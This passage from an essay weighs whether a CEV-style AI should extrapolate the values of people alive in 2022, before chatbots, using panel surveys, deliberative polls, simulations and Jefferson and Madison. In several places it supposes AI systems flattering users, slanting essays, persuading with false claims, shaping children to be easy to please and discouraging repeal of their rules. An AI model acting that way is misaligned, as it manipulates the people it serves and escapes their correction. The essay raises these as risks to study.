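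To find out how often individuals change, Kiley and Vaisey used panels from the same survey, in which interviewers questioned the same people three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They tested 183 questions and scales about behaviour and opinion. Suppose someone answers yes in the first interview and no in the second. If they have changed their mind for good, they will probably answer no again in the third. If they have a settled view and one answer was a slip or a passing mood, the first two answers predict the third equally well. For each question, Kiley and Vaisey estimated a number φ, which measures how much better the second answer predicts the third than the first does. It is 0.5 if views are settled and approaches 1 if changes last.

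One question asked whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If their views had been settled, about half of them, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. About 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, therefore seem to have changed their views for good. φ for this question was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the other questions.

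On about 40% of the questions, people showed no sign of lasting change. On most of the rest, fewer than 1% of people seemed to have changed for good, and no question reached 5%. Opinions on race, gender and family were mostly settled by the time people turned 18 and became eligible for the survey. Whether people called themselves liberal or conservative hardly changed after 30. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that much cultural change comes from cohort replacement.

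Yudkowsky describes CEV as trying to approximate what would happen if someone gave a person new knowledge, had them think for a year and then watched them grow up for fifty more. The panel study suggests that the years alone would do little to change most people's moral views, so most of the change would have to come from the new knowledge and the thinking.

#### Same-sex marriage

Attitudes toward gay rights were an exception. All six questions about them showed lasting change, and the evidence was unusually strong for same-sex marriage. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that public attention and an active movement made more people than usual willing to reconsider. Support for legalizing marijuana also grew during these years, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

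Kiley and Vaisey note that public attention is limited, so only a few opinions can change this quickly at once. This helps the case for idealization, because a population with unlimited time to think could give every question the attention that same-sex marriage received, including questions that no movement had yet raised. But somebody would still have to raise those questions. Movements do this by making other people uncomfortable, and an extrapolation might not create that discomfort.

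Idealizing an American opponent of same-sex marriage from 1990 also looks fairly easy. Many such people had a gay son, sister or friend and didn't know it. Telling them would correct a factual mistake, just as telling Fred which box holds the diamond would, though how they responded might depend on a long conversation with that person. Among people who merely followed their party's leaders, the change would depend on which leaders the extrapolation included.

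#### How far the panel evidence goes

The method can't detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction by the same amount, because a constant in the model absorbs it. A society-wide change in views might look partly like that. Errors in people's answers push φ towards 0.5, which makes views look more settled than they are. The study also followed each person for only four years.

Longer studies find more change. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch 2023) combined six long-running panel studies to find out why earlier research disagreed. It found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, partly depending on their past experiences, though these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. Kiley and Vaisey also found a hint of continued change. Older people changed more than younger ones on whether ageing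 parents should live with their children, possibly because few people have to think about this when they are young. An idealization that supplied only arguments would miss changes that come from having a child or a sick parent.

If adults' moral views rarely change in ordinary life, as the panel studies suggest, chatbots have probably changed fewer of them since 2022 than one might expect from the persuasion experiments. An anchor date would then remove little AI influence from people who were already adults. But the panels ended in 2014, so they can't show how adults respond to chatbots, which are a new kind of influence. The anchor date would matter most for people who were children in 2022, because their views were still forming. The idealization of a twelve-year-old would have to start from the child's opinions or from a guess at the views they would have held as an adult without AI.

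### What a weekend of deliberation changes

People rarely change their views, but they also rarely get balanced information and time to discuss it, so this doesn't show what they would think if they had both. Deliberative polls test that by surveying a random sample of the public, bringing them together to learn about and discuss an issue, and then asking the same questions again. The aim is to find out what the public would think under good conditions, which makes these polls the closest thing to an experiment on idealization.

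*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a deliberation experiment that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three stayed to the end. They read briefing papers that experts with opposing views had checked, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts. The groups did not have to reach agreement, and participants gave their final answers in private. Another 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

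The participants rated 47 policy proposals, 26 of which divided Republicans and Democrats sharply. Some of the shifts were very large:

- Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic opposition to the idea rose from 58% to 75%.
- Republican support for DACA, a programme that protects people whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. Democratic support rose from 89% to 95%.
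- Support among Democrats for the most ambitious plans to redistribute wealth fell by as much as 40 percentage points.

The comparison group hardly changed. Stanford News (2021), reporting an early version of the results, wrote that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, 19 of them significantly. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, explained that "people began to see one another as human beings". The shifts went left on immigration and right on the economy, so the weekend didn't simply push everyone towards one side's politics.

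Discussion seems to change opinions more than reading does. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls that tested the two separately and found that people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. If that holds for moral questions, the "knew more" part of CEV would contribute much less than the part about growing up together. This finding also supports the compromise of letting idealized people talk in small groups.

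#### Whether the shifts lasted

Ten months later, in July 2020, the researchers asked the participants again about the 26 divisive proposals. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) turned the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
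| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Most of the movement had disappeared, and the differences that remained seemed to vanish in a comparison with people who hadn't attended. The weekend did have a lasting effect on political engagement, and participants' voting a year later differed from the comparison group's.

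Fishkin and colleagues don't think the return to old opinions undermines the poll, which was meant to show what people think when they have just weighed the arguments. Afterwards their memories fade, and they go back to their usual friends and news. Defenders of CEV could make a similar argument, because the AI would act on the idealized view without anyone having to keep holding it.

But the persuasion experiments with chatbots followed the same pattern, with a large shift at first and little of it left months later. The proposal treats the chatbot's shift as an influence to exclude and the deliberative one as a step towards people's real values. Since neither shift lasted, the distinction has to be justified by how each came about. In Dallas, people heard both sides and could question the experts, while the chatbots argued for one side and could make far more claims. This favours choosing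 a procedure that the anchor population would consider fair, and it means the result depends on the fairness of the procedure.

#### How far such polls stand in for idealization

A weekend is short compared with the years of reflection assumed in CEV, so the polls may understate how far idealized people's views would move. The direction may also differ, since people who become more moderate over a weekend might become more radical over thirty years.

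The polls also dealt with questions the country was already debating. Their organizers could write a balanced summary of the refugee debate because both sides had well-known arguments. The hardest cases of moral progress concern practices that almost nobody questioned, so even a briefing meant to be balanced would have presented only one side. A deliberative poll of Greek citizens on how to honour dead soldiers might have been well run and still never raised the question of whether to admire war.

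The Dallas participants were registered voters, so the immigrants without citizenship whose lives they discussed couldn't take part, much as enslaved people would have been left out of a poll of the voters of 1800. It is encouraging that many Republicans became more sympathetic to these immigrants anyway, but a meeting that included them would have given stronger evidence.

Finally, the parties didn't necessarily make moral progress by moving closer together. Someone who thinks the original Republican position on refugees was correct will think the weekend made people's views worse. The poll can show that reflection changes people's views, but judging whether the change is an improvement requires a separate moral view.

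### Whether there is any progress to recover

Anti-realists in ethics, who deny that there are moral facts independent of what people value, can reply that the objection assumes such facts. On their view, when people today call abolition progress, they mean that earlier values moved towards their own. People of any period would say the same about the changes that led to their values. Anti-realists can therefore hold that an idealized population that reaches different values from ours hasn't missed any moral facts.

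Yudkowsky leans partly this way. He thinks it quite unlikely that there is one grand theory of morality for people to discover, and expects them to settle moral questions by making decisions. CEV is meant to extrapolate how they do so. Arbital adds that someone who asks what is right is asking what their idealized self would want. Their values when they ask determine what the question means, so if they later came to want murder, that wouldn't make murder right. But two people may be asking different questions. If idealized Greeks still wanted glorious deaths, they would be right about their own question, and a modern person who objected would also be right about theirs.

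This reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. An anti-realist can still dislike a world run on idealized Greek values, just as people in 2022 can want to avoid errors they would regret on reflection. An enslaved American in 1800 wanted freedom whether or not there are moral facts, and an extrapolation that ignored this would have failed someone alive at the time. But the reply does remove the demand that the idealized people of 2022 come to believe whatever people in 2200 will believe. By the standards of 2022, they lose nothing if they don't, although people born later may disagree.

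The reply also creates a problem for the proposal itself. If there is no independent standard for judging moral change, then a society that comes to prefer chatbots to friends has changed but hasn't become worse. A supporter of the anchor date can answer that the people of 2022 would have objected to that change. But many of them would also have objected to some changes that a political movement or their own grandchildren would later bring about. The proposal can exclude AI influence and accept the rest only if they would have objected to AI as a cause, even where they would have liked the result. Some surely would have, but others wouldn't have cared where a good argument came from.

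## How much the starting population changes the result

Using an anchor date is worth the extra work only if idealizing the people of 2022 gives a different result from idealizing today's people. If idealization leads every starting population to the same conclusions, it removes AI influence along the way, so we could start with today's people and wouldn't need to reconstruct what anyone thought in 2022. If different starting populations reach different conclusions, the anchor population's mistakes also affect the result.

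Starting-point dependence is how much the idealized values vary with the population they are extrapolated from. One objection to starting from the population before widespread AI use is that doing so is useless if dependence is low and harmful if it is high. The first claim seems right. The second relies on comparing the earlier population with people who have no errors, but the alternative is today's people, who have errors of their own, including any that AI caused. High dependence therefore doesn't settle which population is the better starting point.

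### The Europeans of 1300

In an online discussion, someone asked why CEV should start only from people alive now. A sceptic replied that modern Westerners would probably hate the result of extrapolating the Europeans alive in 1300, and that our descendants would hate the result of extrapolating us. A defender of CEV answered that a good extrapolation should be broad and effective enough that starting from people in another century wouldn't noticeably change the outcome. The defender guessed that the outcome would depend mostly on the procedure and only slightly on the starting group.

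The defender didn't argue for this guess, saying that the reasons would need a separate post. The sceptic pointed out that nobody expects a machine that values only paperclips to reach humanity's conclusions by reflecting. So the starting point must matter if it is far enough from ours, and the question is whether the Europeans of 1300 are close enough to us to reach the same conclusions. The defender could argue that CEV has people grow up together, which might reproduce the social changes that led from ancient Greek values to modern ones. But this assumes that history could hardly have gone any other way, and growing up together would let in cruel social changes along with good ones.

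The Europeans of 1300 are a much harder test than the people of 2022, because they would have to make up seven centuries of change rather than four years. A procedure that failed badly with the medieval population might still lose very little with the recent one. AI influence has also had only four years to build up since ChatGPT's release, so starting from the people of 2022 might avoid very little of it.

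Some recent work on AI questions whether people's values would converge at all. *Positive Alignment* doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent end point, and takes as its target many actors with different goals. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that an AI should help people discover. On its account, people's morality is detailed and particular to their own culture. If so, the population of 2022 contains hundreds of starting points, and people's idealized wishes might agree on little. Moving the date by a few years would then change the result much less than adding or removing a culture.

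### Simulations of people reflecting

In a standard philosophical account, a person improves their moral views by adjusting general principles to fit their judgements about particular cases, and the judgements to fit the principles, until the two agree. The result is called reflective equilibrium. Critics have objected since the 1970s that people who start from different judgements will end in different equilibria.

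Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, tested this objection by computer. In one of his examples, a person starts with three judgements:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- Nobody may push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone explains the judgements about the judge and the push, but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. The person can give up that judgement or look for another principle. The simulation decides by comparing scores:

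score = 0.55 × fit + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Fit is how well the principles account for the judgements. Systematicity is high when a few principles cover many cases, and faithfulness is how close the judgements stay to the original ones. With these weights, the simulated person adopts the principle and gives up the judgement about diverting the trolley.

Freivogel then ran the simulation with abstract sentences in place of trolleys, giving pairs of simulated people the same arguments but different random judgements. In 2,444 pairs, each person had exactly one possible end point, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) both people reached the same one. People who started closer together tended to end closer together, but reflection increased their similarity only slightly. When he tried every possible set of starting judgements, typically about 870 sets led to only 22 end points.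 Even so, every sentence was accepted in at least one end point and rejected in another.

These results suggest that idealization would usually lead the people of 2022 and people today to similar end points, because their starting judgements are much closer together than two random sets of judgements. But even when two people's starting judgements were compatible, their end points contradicted each other 17% of the time.

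Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found even less agreement. Each of their ten simulated people sorts cases one at a time by a rule made up of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the typical case or change the limit. Everyone was certain to reach an equilibrium, but the group rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. People who started with the same rule and intuitions could still reach different equilibria because they resolved conflicts differently.

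The model probably exaggerates this effect because simulated people never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, so early choices restrict all the later ones. Someone who reflected for years could revisit earlier choices. Still, the result suggests that some variation comes from the procedure and would remain whichever population the AI started from. If a model of Ruth accepts programs as counsellors under certain conditions in 70 runs out of 100, starting from today's Ruth might raise that to 75, but the outcome would still vary between runs.

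CEV lets people talk to one another, but neither simulation does. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real communities reach agreement partly by talking, and the weekend in Dallas brought the parties closer on most of the proposals that divided them. Both simulations may therefore underestimate how far idealized people would converge.

Differences between the end points might also not matter much. Yudkowsky expects that programmers who start from different satisfactory definitions of volition might arrive at different stable results, and he accepts this as long as each one is a nice place to live. Some defenders of CEV argue similarly that an outcome picked at random from those good reflection could produce would be far better than today's world. This answers the dilemma if all the likely end points are good, but supporters of an anchor date fear that AI influence could lead people to a bad one.

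### A model with one end point

A simple model can show what the dilemma leaves out. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a single number from 0 to 100 describes a population's values, and idealization pulls every population towards the same point, c. A population that starts at v ends at

f(v) = c + k(v − c).

k is the share of the distance to c that remains after idealization, so it measures how much the result depends on the starting point. If k is 0, everyone arrives at c. If k is 1, idealization changes nothing, and serving the result amounts to freezing the starting values.

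Suppose c is 80, k is 0.5, and the anchor population starts at 40. Since the anchor date, people have moved up 6 points through real learning, g, which would have happened without AI. AI influence, a, has moved them by some further amount, up or down. Without AI, today's people would be at 46, and idealizing them would give f(46) = 63. This is the benchmark because it includes the learning and leaves out the AI influence.

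| Starting population | Start | Idealized result | Distance from 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor population | 40 | 60 | 3 |
| Today's people, a = 2 | 48 | 64 | 1 |
| Today's people, a = −10 | 36 | 58 | 5 |

Today's people come closer to the benchmark than the anchor population does if the AI influence is small, but end up further away if it is large and harmful. The anchor population misses by k × g because it lacks the learning, and today's people miss by k × |a|. Since k multiplies both errors, it doesn't affect which group is closer. If k were 0.1, the three distances would shrink to 0.6, 0.2 and 1, but stay in the same order.

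The more strongly idealization converges, the less the choice of starting population matters. Which population is better depends instead on whether AI has changed people's values more than everything else they have learned since the anchor date has. Both changes since 2022 are probably small for most adults, but they could be large for people who were children then.

### A model with two end points

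In the model above, populations that start close together always end close together. Some of Freivogel's compatible pairs ended in contradiction, which suggests that this isn't always true. Suppose instead that populations starting at 50 or above end at 80, and those starting below 50 end at 20. The starting number might measure how willing people are to listen to those they look down on. A population that starts at 50 or above keeps hearing objections and correcting itself, while one that starts lower uses its extra time to find better arguments for its prejudices.

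| What happens | Anchor start | Learning | AI influence | Today's start | Result from anchor | Result from today's people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The anchor saves the result | 52 | +2 | −8 | 46 | 80 | 20 |
| The anchor ruins the result | 48 | +5 | −1 | 52 | 20 | 80 |
| AI influence saves the result | 40 | +6 | +4 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

In the case where the 2022 anchor prevents a bad result, people were just willing enough to listen that year, and chatbots that flattered them later made them less patient with their opponents. In the case where the anchor causes a bad result, a political movement has taught people to listen since 2022, and the anchor leaves out that change. The bottom row uses the starting point and the learning from the previous model. Without AI, today's people would be at 46 and end at 20, so they need the increase that chatbots gave them.

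A few points of influence can determine the result if a population is near the threshold, but not if it is far away. The four years since 2022 therefore matter more than the first model suggests. Choosing a starting population is also harder, because nobody knows where the threshold is or whether there is one.

An AI could idealize both populations and compare the results. If the results agreed on a question, the choice of population wouldn't matter there. If they disagreed, the AI could leave the matter open, as Yudkowsky wants it to do when humanity's course is unpredictable. It could also refrain from anything that either population strongly opposed, in line with his rule that preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. This would catch the cases in the table, where the results differ, but not a case in which both populations were below the threshold and reached the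 same bad result. It would still require reconstructing the anchor population.

### When the anchor clearly helps

In the model with one end point, idealization reduces both errors by the same factor. Real idealization might correct one kind of error much better than the other. Let m be the share of the missed learning that is still missing after idealization, and let n be the share of the AI influence that survives it. The anchor population then misses the benchmark by m × g and today's people miss it by n × |a|, so the anchor is better when

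m × g < n × |a|.

Suppose idealization supplies nearly all the learning the anchor population missed (m = 0.1) but removes hardly any of AI's influence on today's people (n = 0.9). If the missed learning is worth 6 points and the AI influence is −2, the error is 0.6 when starting from the anchor population and 1.8 when starting from today's people. The anchor is more accurate even though AI changed people much less than learning did. If the shares are reversed (m = 0.9, n = 0.1) and the AI influence is −10, the error is 5.4 for the anchor and only 1 for today's people. The anchor therefore clearly helps when idealization supplies the missed learning but does not undo AI influence.

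The condition on learning holds best for facts. An AI can tell the Ruth of 2022 what happened in a trial of helpline programs, and she needs little else to catch up. The condition holds less well for what people learn from experience, such as caring for a sick parent or living through a movement that made them uncomfortable.

The condition on AI influence fails for most of what researchers have measured, because the persuasion experiments mainly found short-lived changes of opinion that more knowledge could correct. It is more likely to hold when AI changes how people reflect. Suppose today's Ruth has spent years asking a chatbot to settle every hard decision, and now finds an argument convincing when it sounds like the chatbot's. More time to think won't correct this, because she will judge each new argument the same way. Asking her whether she wants the habit to count won't help either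 if she is glad to have it. Someone whose AI companion never contradicts them might lose the wish to reflect. Nobody has yet measured lasting changes of this kind across a population, so they are a plausible but unestablished reason for an anchor date.

AI influence might also affect how much people agree, which a model with one number per population can't represent. This matters because CEV acts on the wishes people agree on. People once got their ideas from different neighbours, teachers and newspapers, so many of their errors differed. If a billion people talk to the same few chatbots, a slight leaning they pick up from them could survive idealization as a wish shared by much of humanity. The AI carrying out CEV would then treat that leaning as humanity's considered view. An anchor population would not have the leaning, although it would keep older errors that most people shared.

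### When AI influence is itself learning

The benchmark of 63 counts all AI influence as error, whether it makes people better or worse. If AI has moved people up by 10, today's people start at 56 and end at 68, which is 5 points from the benchmark. The anchor population ends at 60, only 3 points away, so it looks better. But 68 is closer to 80 than 60 is, so anyone who thinks people would want to end up at 80 should prefer starting from today's people and see AI's influence as an improvement.

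These two ways of scoring conflict only when AI has improved people by more than all their other learning did, which in this example means by more than 6 points. The choice between them depends on what one thinks is wrong with AI influence. Someone who objects to a machine shaping people's values, whatever the result, should use the benchmark, while someone who objects only to the damage should use the distance from 80. The second method requires knowing where 80 is, and an anti-realist would deny that any such point exists apart from what people value.

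Some of AI's influence on people's values is plainly learning. Suppose a man's neighbours believe that his daughter's seizures are a curse. A chatbot explains epilepsy to him, and he stops being ashamed of her. An AI changed his values, but it would be odd to treat the change as contamination when a nurse could have told him the same thing. Starting from the 2022 population loses little here, since idealization would give the man of 2022 the same facts. It loses more when the learning comes from practice. A woman who has always given in to her father might practise disagreeing with him by talking to a chatbot, and find after a year that she can do it and wants other things from her life. Telling the woman of 2022 that this is possible might not have the same effect.

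Supporters of an anchor date can reply that people also learn from books and nurses, and that the problem with chatbots is that their influence depends too little on whether what they say is true. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. One way to separate learning from mere influence is to ask whether a person would keep a new view after finding out exactly how they came to hold it. The father would keep his after reading the whole conversation, but someone who discovered that an assistant had slanted their essay might not keep theirs. The test is weakest for people who have come to trust chatbots without reservation, because learning that a view came from a chatbot would only make them more confident in it.

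Good and bad influences can also nearly cancel out in the model. An overall AI influence of +2 might consist of 12 points of learning and 10 points of damage, which would make today's people look like an excellent starting point. But a father's better understanding of epilepsy doesn't make up for his no longer listening to anyone who contradicts his chatbot.

The idealized anchor population could instead judge what AI has changed. The AI would show it each change in people's values since 2022, explain how the change came about, and let it adopt the ones it endorsed. It would probably adopt the father's new view at once and the woman's after hearing her story. This would keep much of what people have learned while leaving the decision to people whom chatbots hadn't influenced before the process began. But a widower who says his AI companion got him through the worst year of his life would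 have to convince people who had never talked to one.

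## People born after the anchor date

The widower was alive in 2022, so the extrapolation starts partly from him, though as he was before he had ever talked to an AI companion. Suppose that Ruth, the helpline volunteer, has a granddaughter called Maya, born in March 2024. Maya did not exist in 2022, so the extrapolation cannot start from her, and a fixed anchor date excludes her permanently.

An AI could count Maya's interests, meaning that her health, pain and happiness give it reasons to act. It could also count her values, meaning that her view of what matters helps set its goals. CEV counts dogs' interests because people care about dogs, but it doesn't extrapolate dogs' values. An AI that served the idealized people of 2022 would want Maya to be healthy and happy, since Ruth and most other grandparents want that. But if Maya grew up believing that a life spent mainly with AI friends was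 a good one, the AI would treat her belief as a fact to consider when serving her interests, not as a reason to revise its idea of a good life.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in 2020 that anyone who builds an AI on people's ethical views has to decide whose views to include, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. He calls the first question "standing". Designers can't leave standing to the AI, because the AI needs an answer before it can work out what people want. An anchor date settles standing by date of birth, even if designers chose the date only to keep out AI influence.

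### How many people the date leaves out

The United Nations put the world's population at 8 billion on 15 November 2022, two weeks before the anchor date, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* gives 8.30 billion for 2026. Roughly 130 million children are born each year, or about 520 million in four years. Around 20 million of them have died, so about 500 million people born after the anchor date are alive now, or 6% of the world's population. More than 200 million members of the anchor population died over the same four years.

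The oldest people born after the anchor date will turn 18 at the end of 2040, when everyone born after that date will make up about a quarter of the world's population. If births stay near 130 million a year, about 4.8 billion people will have been born after the anchor date by 2060, and perhaps 4.6 billion of them will still be alive. *Axios* (2026), a Russian news item from RZN.info, reports a US Census Bureau projection of up to 10.23 billion people in that year. With a population of that size, people born after the anchor date would be 45% of the world in 2060 and would reach half around 2064.

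This estimate is rough. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute, cited in the same news item, expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. But fewer births would reduce both the total and the number of later-born people, so the date when later-born people make up half of the world would probably move by only a few years. As a quick check, that date comes when the world's median age equals the number of years since the anchor date. The median is now about 31 and rising, so later-born people are unlikely to reach half before the mid-2050s. The last members of the anchor population, who were babies in 2022, will probably die around 2140.

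Children eventually become old enough to vote, but people born after the anchor date, like Maya, would never join the anchor population. Leaving these people out looks harmless for now because none of them is older than four, and no country lets four-year-olds vote.

### Why CEV starts from the living

CEV leaves people out too, and Arbital gives several reasons for drawing the line around everyone now alive.

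One reason to include only living people is that they could agree on this line without much negotiation, because it includes everyone who might fight over the project. Other reasons for the line have difficulty justifying the exclusion of the dead. The idealized wishes of the physicist Leo Szilard and the mathematician I. J. Good would probably not be strange, and Good helped to bring the project about. But Szilard can't contest being left out, and the idealized living can decide to consult him if they think that would be fair.

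Another reason to include people is that they will live in the future that the AI shapes. For this reason, Arbital includes very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and people frozen in the hope of revival, although they can't support or oppose the project any more than Szilard can. Ignoring powerless living people might also offend their relatives, and it seems worse than ignoring powerless dead people.

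The remaining reason is trust that idealized people will extend their concern to whoever deserves it. If mammals' wishes ought to count, nearly everyone should realize this on reflection, and the AI will then act on it. Putting mammals in the extrapolation base when their wishes ought not to count would build in a mistake that reflection couldn't correct. Idealized animals might also want alarming things, such as to become gods who rule over other, suffering animals. Yudkowsky would likewise start from humanity and let the extrapolated majority decide whether to give chimpanzees citizenship in the next round.

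Arbital recognizes that trust alone proves too much. The people who build the AI could extrapolate only themselves, arguing in the same way that their idealized selves would include everyone else if that were right. The rest of humanity is here to object, and that stops them.

The argument from trust still applies with a past anchor. The idealized people of 2022 could care about Maya, and could even decide to give her a say, which seems a much smaller step than giving one to chimpanzees. But "everyone alive on 29 November 2022" is harder to agree on than "everyone alive", because people can argue for a date in 2010 or 2024 instead. It also excludes people who can complain, as Maya's parents can now and she can herself before long.

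The argument from presence counts against the anchor date. The base population includes more than 200 million people who have died since 2022 and will never live with the result, but excludes the 500 million people born since then who will. Both numbers grow every year.

#### Choosing the base for the quality of its values

A supporter of the anchor date could reply that the base is meant to find good values, not to give people their due, and that it consists of the people of 2022 because AI hadn't yet influenced them. But this reasoning could justify a much narrower base. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an online post, proposes extrapolating a small group, such as living Nobel Prize winners in the sciences. There would be fewer brains to scan and less disagreement to resolve, and the post considers the loss of everyone else's vote trivial compared with the joy and suffering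 at stake. It adds that the group might later choose to include everyone.

One reader objected that Nobel winners differ from other people mostly in being clever, and CEV already extrapolates what people would want if they were cleverer. The same objection applies to excluding Maya, unless AI's influence on her values would survive idealization.

People have also long worried about leaving some to the goodwill of others. The philosopher James Mill argued in 1820 that women and children did not need the vote, because the interests of their husbands and fathers already included theirs. Hardly anyone now accepts this argument for women, and people accept it for children mainly because childhood is temporary.

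#### Who decides who decides

Political theorists call the underlying difficulty the boundary problem. A group can't vote on who belongs to it, because someone first has to decide who may vote. A commenter on Arbital's entry imagines people who disagree about whom to count and how much. One wants equal weight for everyone now living, another would include every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate, and a rich woman wants weight to follow current influence. An old-fashioned man would include all humans who have ever lived, and a woman with many children would include future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these is an obvious stopping point for everyone. People who could bring the project down might even need more than an equal share of influence to keep them from trying.

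One common answer is to include everyone the decision affects. For an AI that could shape the whole future, that means everyone who will ever live, and the AI's own actions will partly determine who those people are. An anchor date avoids this circularity, but the people of 2022 have no better claim to decide than Maya does, except that AI didn't help to form them.

### Jefferson, Madison and the rights of the dead

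Thomas Jefferson and James Madison disagreed about a similar exclusion. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it and enjoy what it yields but do not own it. He reasoned that if a man could burden his land with debts forever, he could spend in his own lifetime what it would yield for several generations, and the land would then belong to the dead.

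Generations overlap, so Jefferson needed a way to decide when one had replaced another. Using a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated that in a society with a constant population, half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that no debt, law or constitution could rightfully last longer. Enforcing a law beyond that term, he wrote, "is an act of force and not of right".

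Nineteen years after the anchor date is November 2041, when the oldest people born after it will have just turned 19. But people now live much longer than they did in Buffon's table. About half of those who were over 21 in 2022 will probably be dead by around 2060, so the same rule with modern lifespans would let the anchor population bind the world for nearly 40 years. Later-born people will also become half of everyone alive at roughly that time.

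Jefferson considered the objection that a new generation can simply repeal the laws it dislikes. He replied that the people can't all assemble, that they are unequally represented, and that factions, bribery and private interests obstruct repeal. He argued that a law that expires by default is easier to control than one that must be repealed. His reply applies more strongly to an AI that serves an anchor population, because its designers might provide no means of repeal, and if they did, the AI could have reasons to discourage people from using it.

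Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), called the idea a great one but doubted that it suited human affairs. He argued that the living have a natural right only to the earth as nature left it, and that they owe something to the dead for the improvements they inherit. He wrote that some debts also benefit people not yet born, as when a nation borrows to repel an invader, and that 19 years may be too short to repay them. He thought it enough that the living not have to pay more than they had received.

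Madison also feared that a constitution that lapsed on a fixed date might leave a country with no government for a time. If property laws lapsed too, he thought, people who wanted to revive the old rights would fight people who wanted to redraw them, and property would lose value as the date approached. He saw no escape except the doctrine of tacit assent, which holds that people born into a society accept its laws unless they object. Without it, everyone would have to approve every law again whenever somebody came of age.

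Part of this argument helps the anchor population. If an AI that served the values of 2022 had cured Maya's illnesses and kept the peace, it might be fair to ask her to accept some of its restrictions in return for these inherited benefits. The appeal to tacit assent is weaker. Silence counts as agreement only if the silent person could have objected with some effect, and Maya's silence would mean little if AI had shaped what she finds objectionable. Madison himself called the doctrine dangerous in practice and hoped that well-designed governments could limit the danger.

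Yudkowsky, unlike Jefferson, is willing to let one generation bind later ones. He expects extrapolated humanity to replace the starting procedure with something it chooses. He guesses that the replacement will include a bill of rights, and that people might make those rights binding on every later system forever, even if their descendants changed their minds. A permanent ban on creating minds to torture them would violate the 19-year rule, but it is hard to see what people born later would lose by it. The case for the rule is stronger when a binding decision concerns how people live, such as how much of their companionship comes from machines.

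### Why including later-born people brings AI influence back

Adding later-born people to the base would also add AI's influence, because everyone's values depend on how they grew up, and these people are growing up with AI. Ruth already had decades of opinions in 2022, so going back to that year removes the influence of chatbots and still leaves her views to work from. Maya was born after chatbots arrived, so she has no earlier views to go back to. Her parents may have asked a chatbot how to get her to sleep, and another may help her learn to read. By the time she has considered views, AI will have had some part in most of them.

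Extrapolating from her first months doesn't solve this. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult, because that plan is in the genes and the parents. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's wishes might produce an enormously capable infant. So somebody has to specify an upbringing, which will determine most of the resulting values.

The youngest members of the anchor population raise the same problem. The base includes a baby born on 28 November 2022 but not one born two days later, though neither had any values to record. The designers have to imagine an upbringing even for the older baby. The anchor date therefore separates two people who differ only in whether ChatGPT had been released when they were born.

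Including later-born people as they turn out would also give the AI a motive to influence them. Bob's earlier self hated the conspiracy content, which is a reason to call the change in him unwelcome. Maya has no earlier self with views on the matter, so an AI could shape her into someone easy to please without going against anything she had ever wanted. It could gain by influencing who has children and how many, because larger groups would have more weight in the base. Kosoy guarded against a version of this by requiring that the AI's user exist before the AI does.

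Including people born after the anchor date would have little effect at first. Suppose AI influence moved each of them by 10 points on the invented 0-to-100 scale used earlier. They would shift the base's average by 0.6 points when they made up 6% of it, and by 5 points when they made up half. But while the shift was still small, they would be too young to add many views of their own.

### Five remedies

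Each of these remedies gives later-born people something, and most of them let some AI influence back in.

| Remedy | What later-born people gain | How AI influence could return |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor people act as trustees | A duty to count their interests | Hardly at all |
| The anchor date moves forward | Membership, some years late | With every new member |
| Designers add modelled people raised without AI | Stand-ins who partly resemble them | Through the data behind the models |
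| The anchor's authority expires | Full control after a fixed term | All at once, when the term ends |
| The living get a veto | The power to refuse | Through refusals that an AI has encouraged |

#### Trustees

A trustee manages property for someone else and must put that person's interests first. Ordinary CEV relies on whatever concern idealized people turn out to have for others, and a trust would make that concern compulsory. This would matter in the case that worried Yudkowsky, where most people, even after idealization, would let others create minds and torture them. Since the victims would not yet exist, nobody in the base would suffer. A duty to count the interests of everyone who comes into existence later would rule out such torture.

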